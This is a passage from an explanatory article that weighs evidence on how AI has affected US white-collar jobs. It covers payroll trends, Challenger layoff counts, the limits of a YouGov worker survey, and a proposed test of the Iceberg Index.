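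White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The remaining 800,000 missing jobs are ones that would have been added if white-collar employment had grown on trend. This part of the estimate depends heavily on the trend. If trend growth after 2019 were half a percentage point lower each year, expected white-collar employment in 2026 would be about 1.15 million lower, and roughly three-quarters of the gap would disappear.

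Even so, the estimate shows how much a layoff count could miss. If AI accounts for only a seventh of the shortfall, that is about 214,000 white-collar jobs, as many as all the AI-cited cuts Challenger counted from 2023 through November 2026. But nobody has established AI's actual share. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

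In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level roles was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. In the broader economy, it had barely changed. This matches the payroll data on young workers, although remote work also tends to be common in industries that use AI widely.

### What workers report

The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,250 employed US adults for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon between July 30 and August 4, 2026. The survey asked whether they had lost a job since 2023 because of AI, "such as AI's automation of your previous job's tasks". About 3% said yes and 95% said no. Dixon describes the results in the Fortune article *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026).

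Dixon takes this as a sign that AI has not yet caused substantial job losses. But applied to 151 million workers, the survey's 3% would mean about 4.5 million lost jobs, or about 25 times the roughly 185,000 AI-cited cuts Challenger had counted from 2023 through July 2026.

Some of that difference could be real, because Challenger doesn't see small layoffs or those that employers explain in other ways. But surveys are unreliable for measuring something so rare. Only about 38 people in the sample said yes. If 2% of respondents misread the question or clicked the wrong answer, most of those 38 could be mistakes. Workers also can't easily know why they lost a job, and some employers may have given them AI as an excuse.

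The survey included only employed people, so it missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another. This probably makes less difference to the total than one might expect, because unemployment was only 4.1% at the time. Even if a quarter of unemployed people had said yes, the share among employed and unemployed people together would have been about 4%. Counting people who had given up looking for work would add to that.

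The omission matters more when comparing losses with gains. About 6% of respondents said they had got a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% said they had received an AI-related promotion. People who gained such jobs were likely to be in the sample because they were working, while some people who lost jobs were not working. The survey therefore can't show that AI has created more jobs than it has eliminated. It also couldn't detect the decline in hiring that the payroll study found, because graduates who were never hired would not be counted as losing a job.

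### Testing the Iceberg Index against job losses

These results don't test the Iceberg Index. The payroll study ranks occupations mainly by exposure scores that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, and the Yale researchers chose their own measures. The Stanford lab plans to try other measures, including a framework published by OpenAI.

A test would be fairly simple if Chopra and colleagues released a score for every occupation. Researchers could hold the 2025 scores fixed and check whether hiring and employment fell more in high-scoring occupations, after allowing for trends that had begun earlier. The ADP data would suit this test because they cover more than 730 occupations and distinguish new hires from people who leave.

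A comparison of states would be much weaker. Their Iceberg scores are so close together that other differences between states could easily hide any effect of AI, and could also create the appearance of one. For example, Virginia has a fairly high score and many federal workers, so the federal job cuts of 2025 might have made the index look like a good predictor of job losses that had nothing to do with AI.

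The payroll results also suggest that exposure alone is a poor guide to who loses work. Employment fell among young people where AI automated tasks but not where it helped workers do them, and experienced workers in the same exposed occupations mostly kept their jobs. The Iceberg Index doesn't separate automation from assistance, and it gives programmers the same score whether they are 23 or 45.
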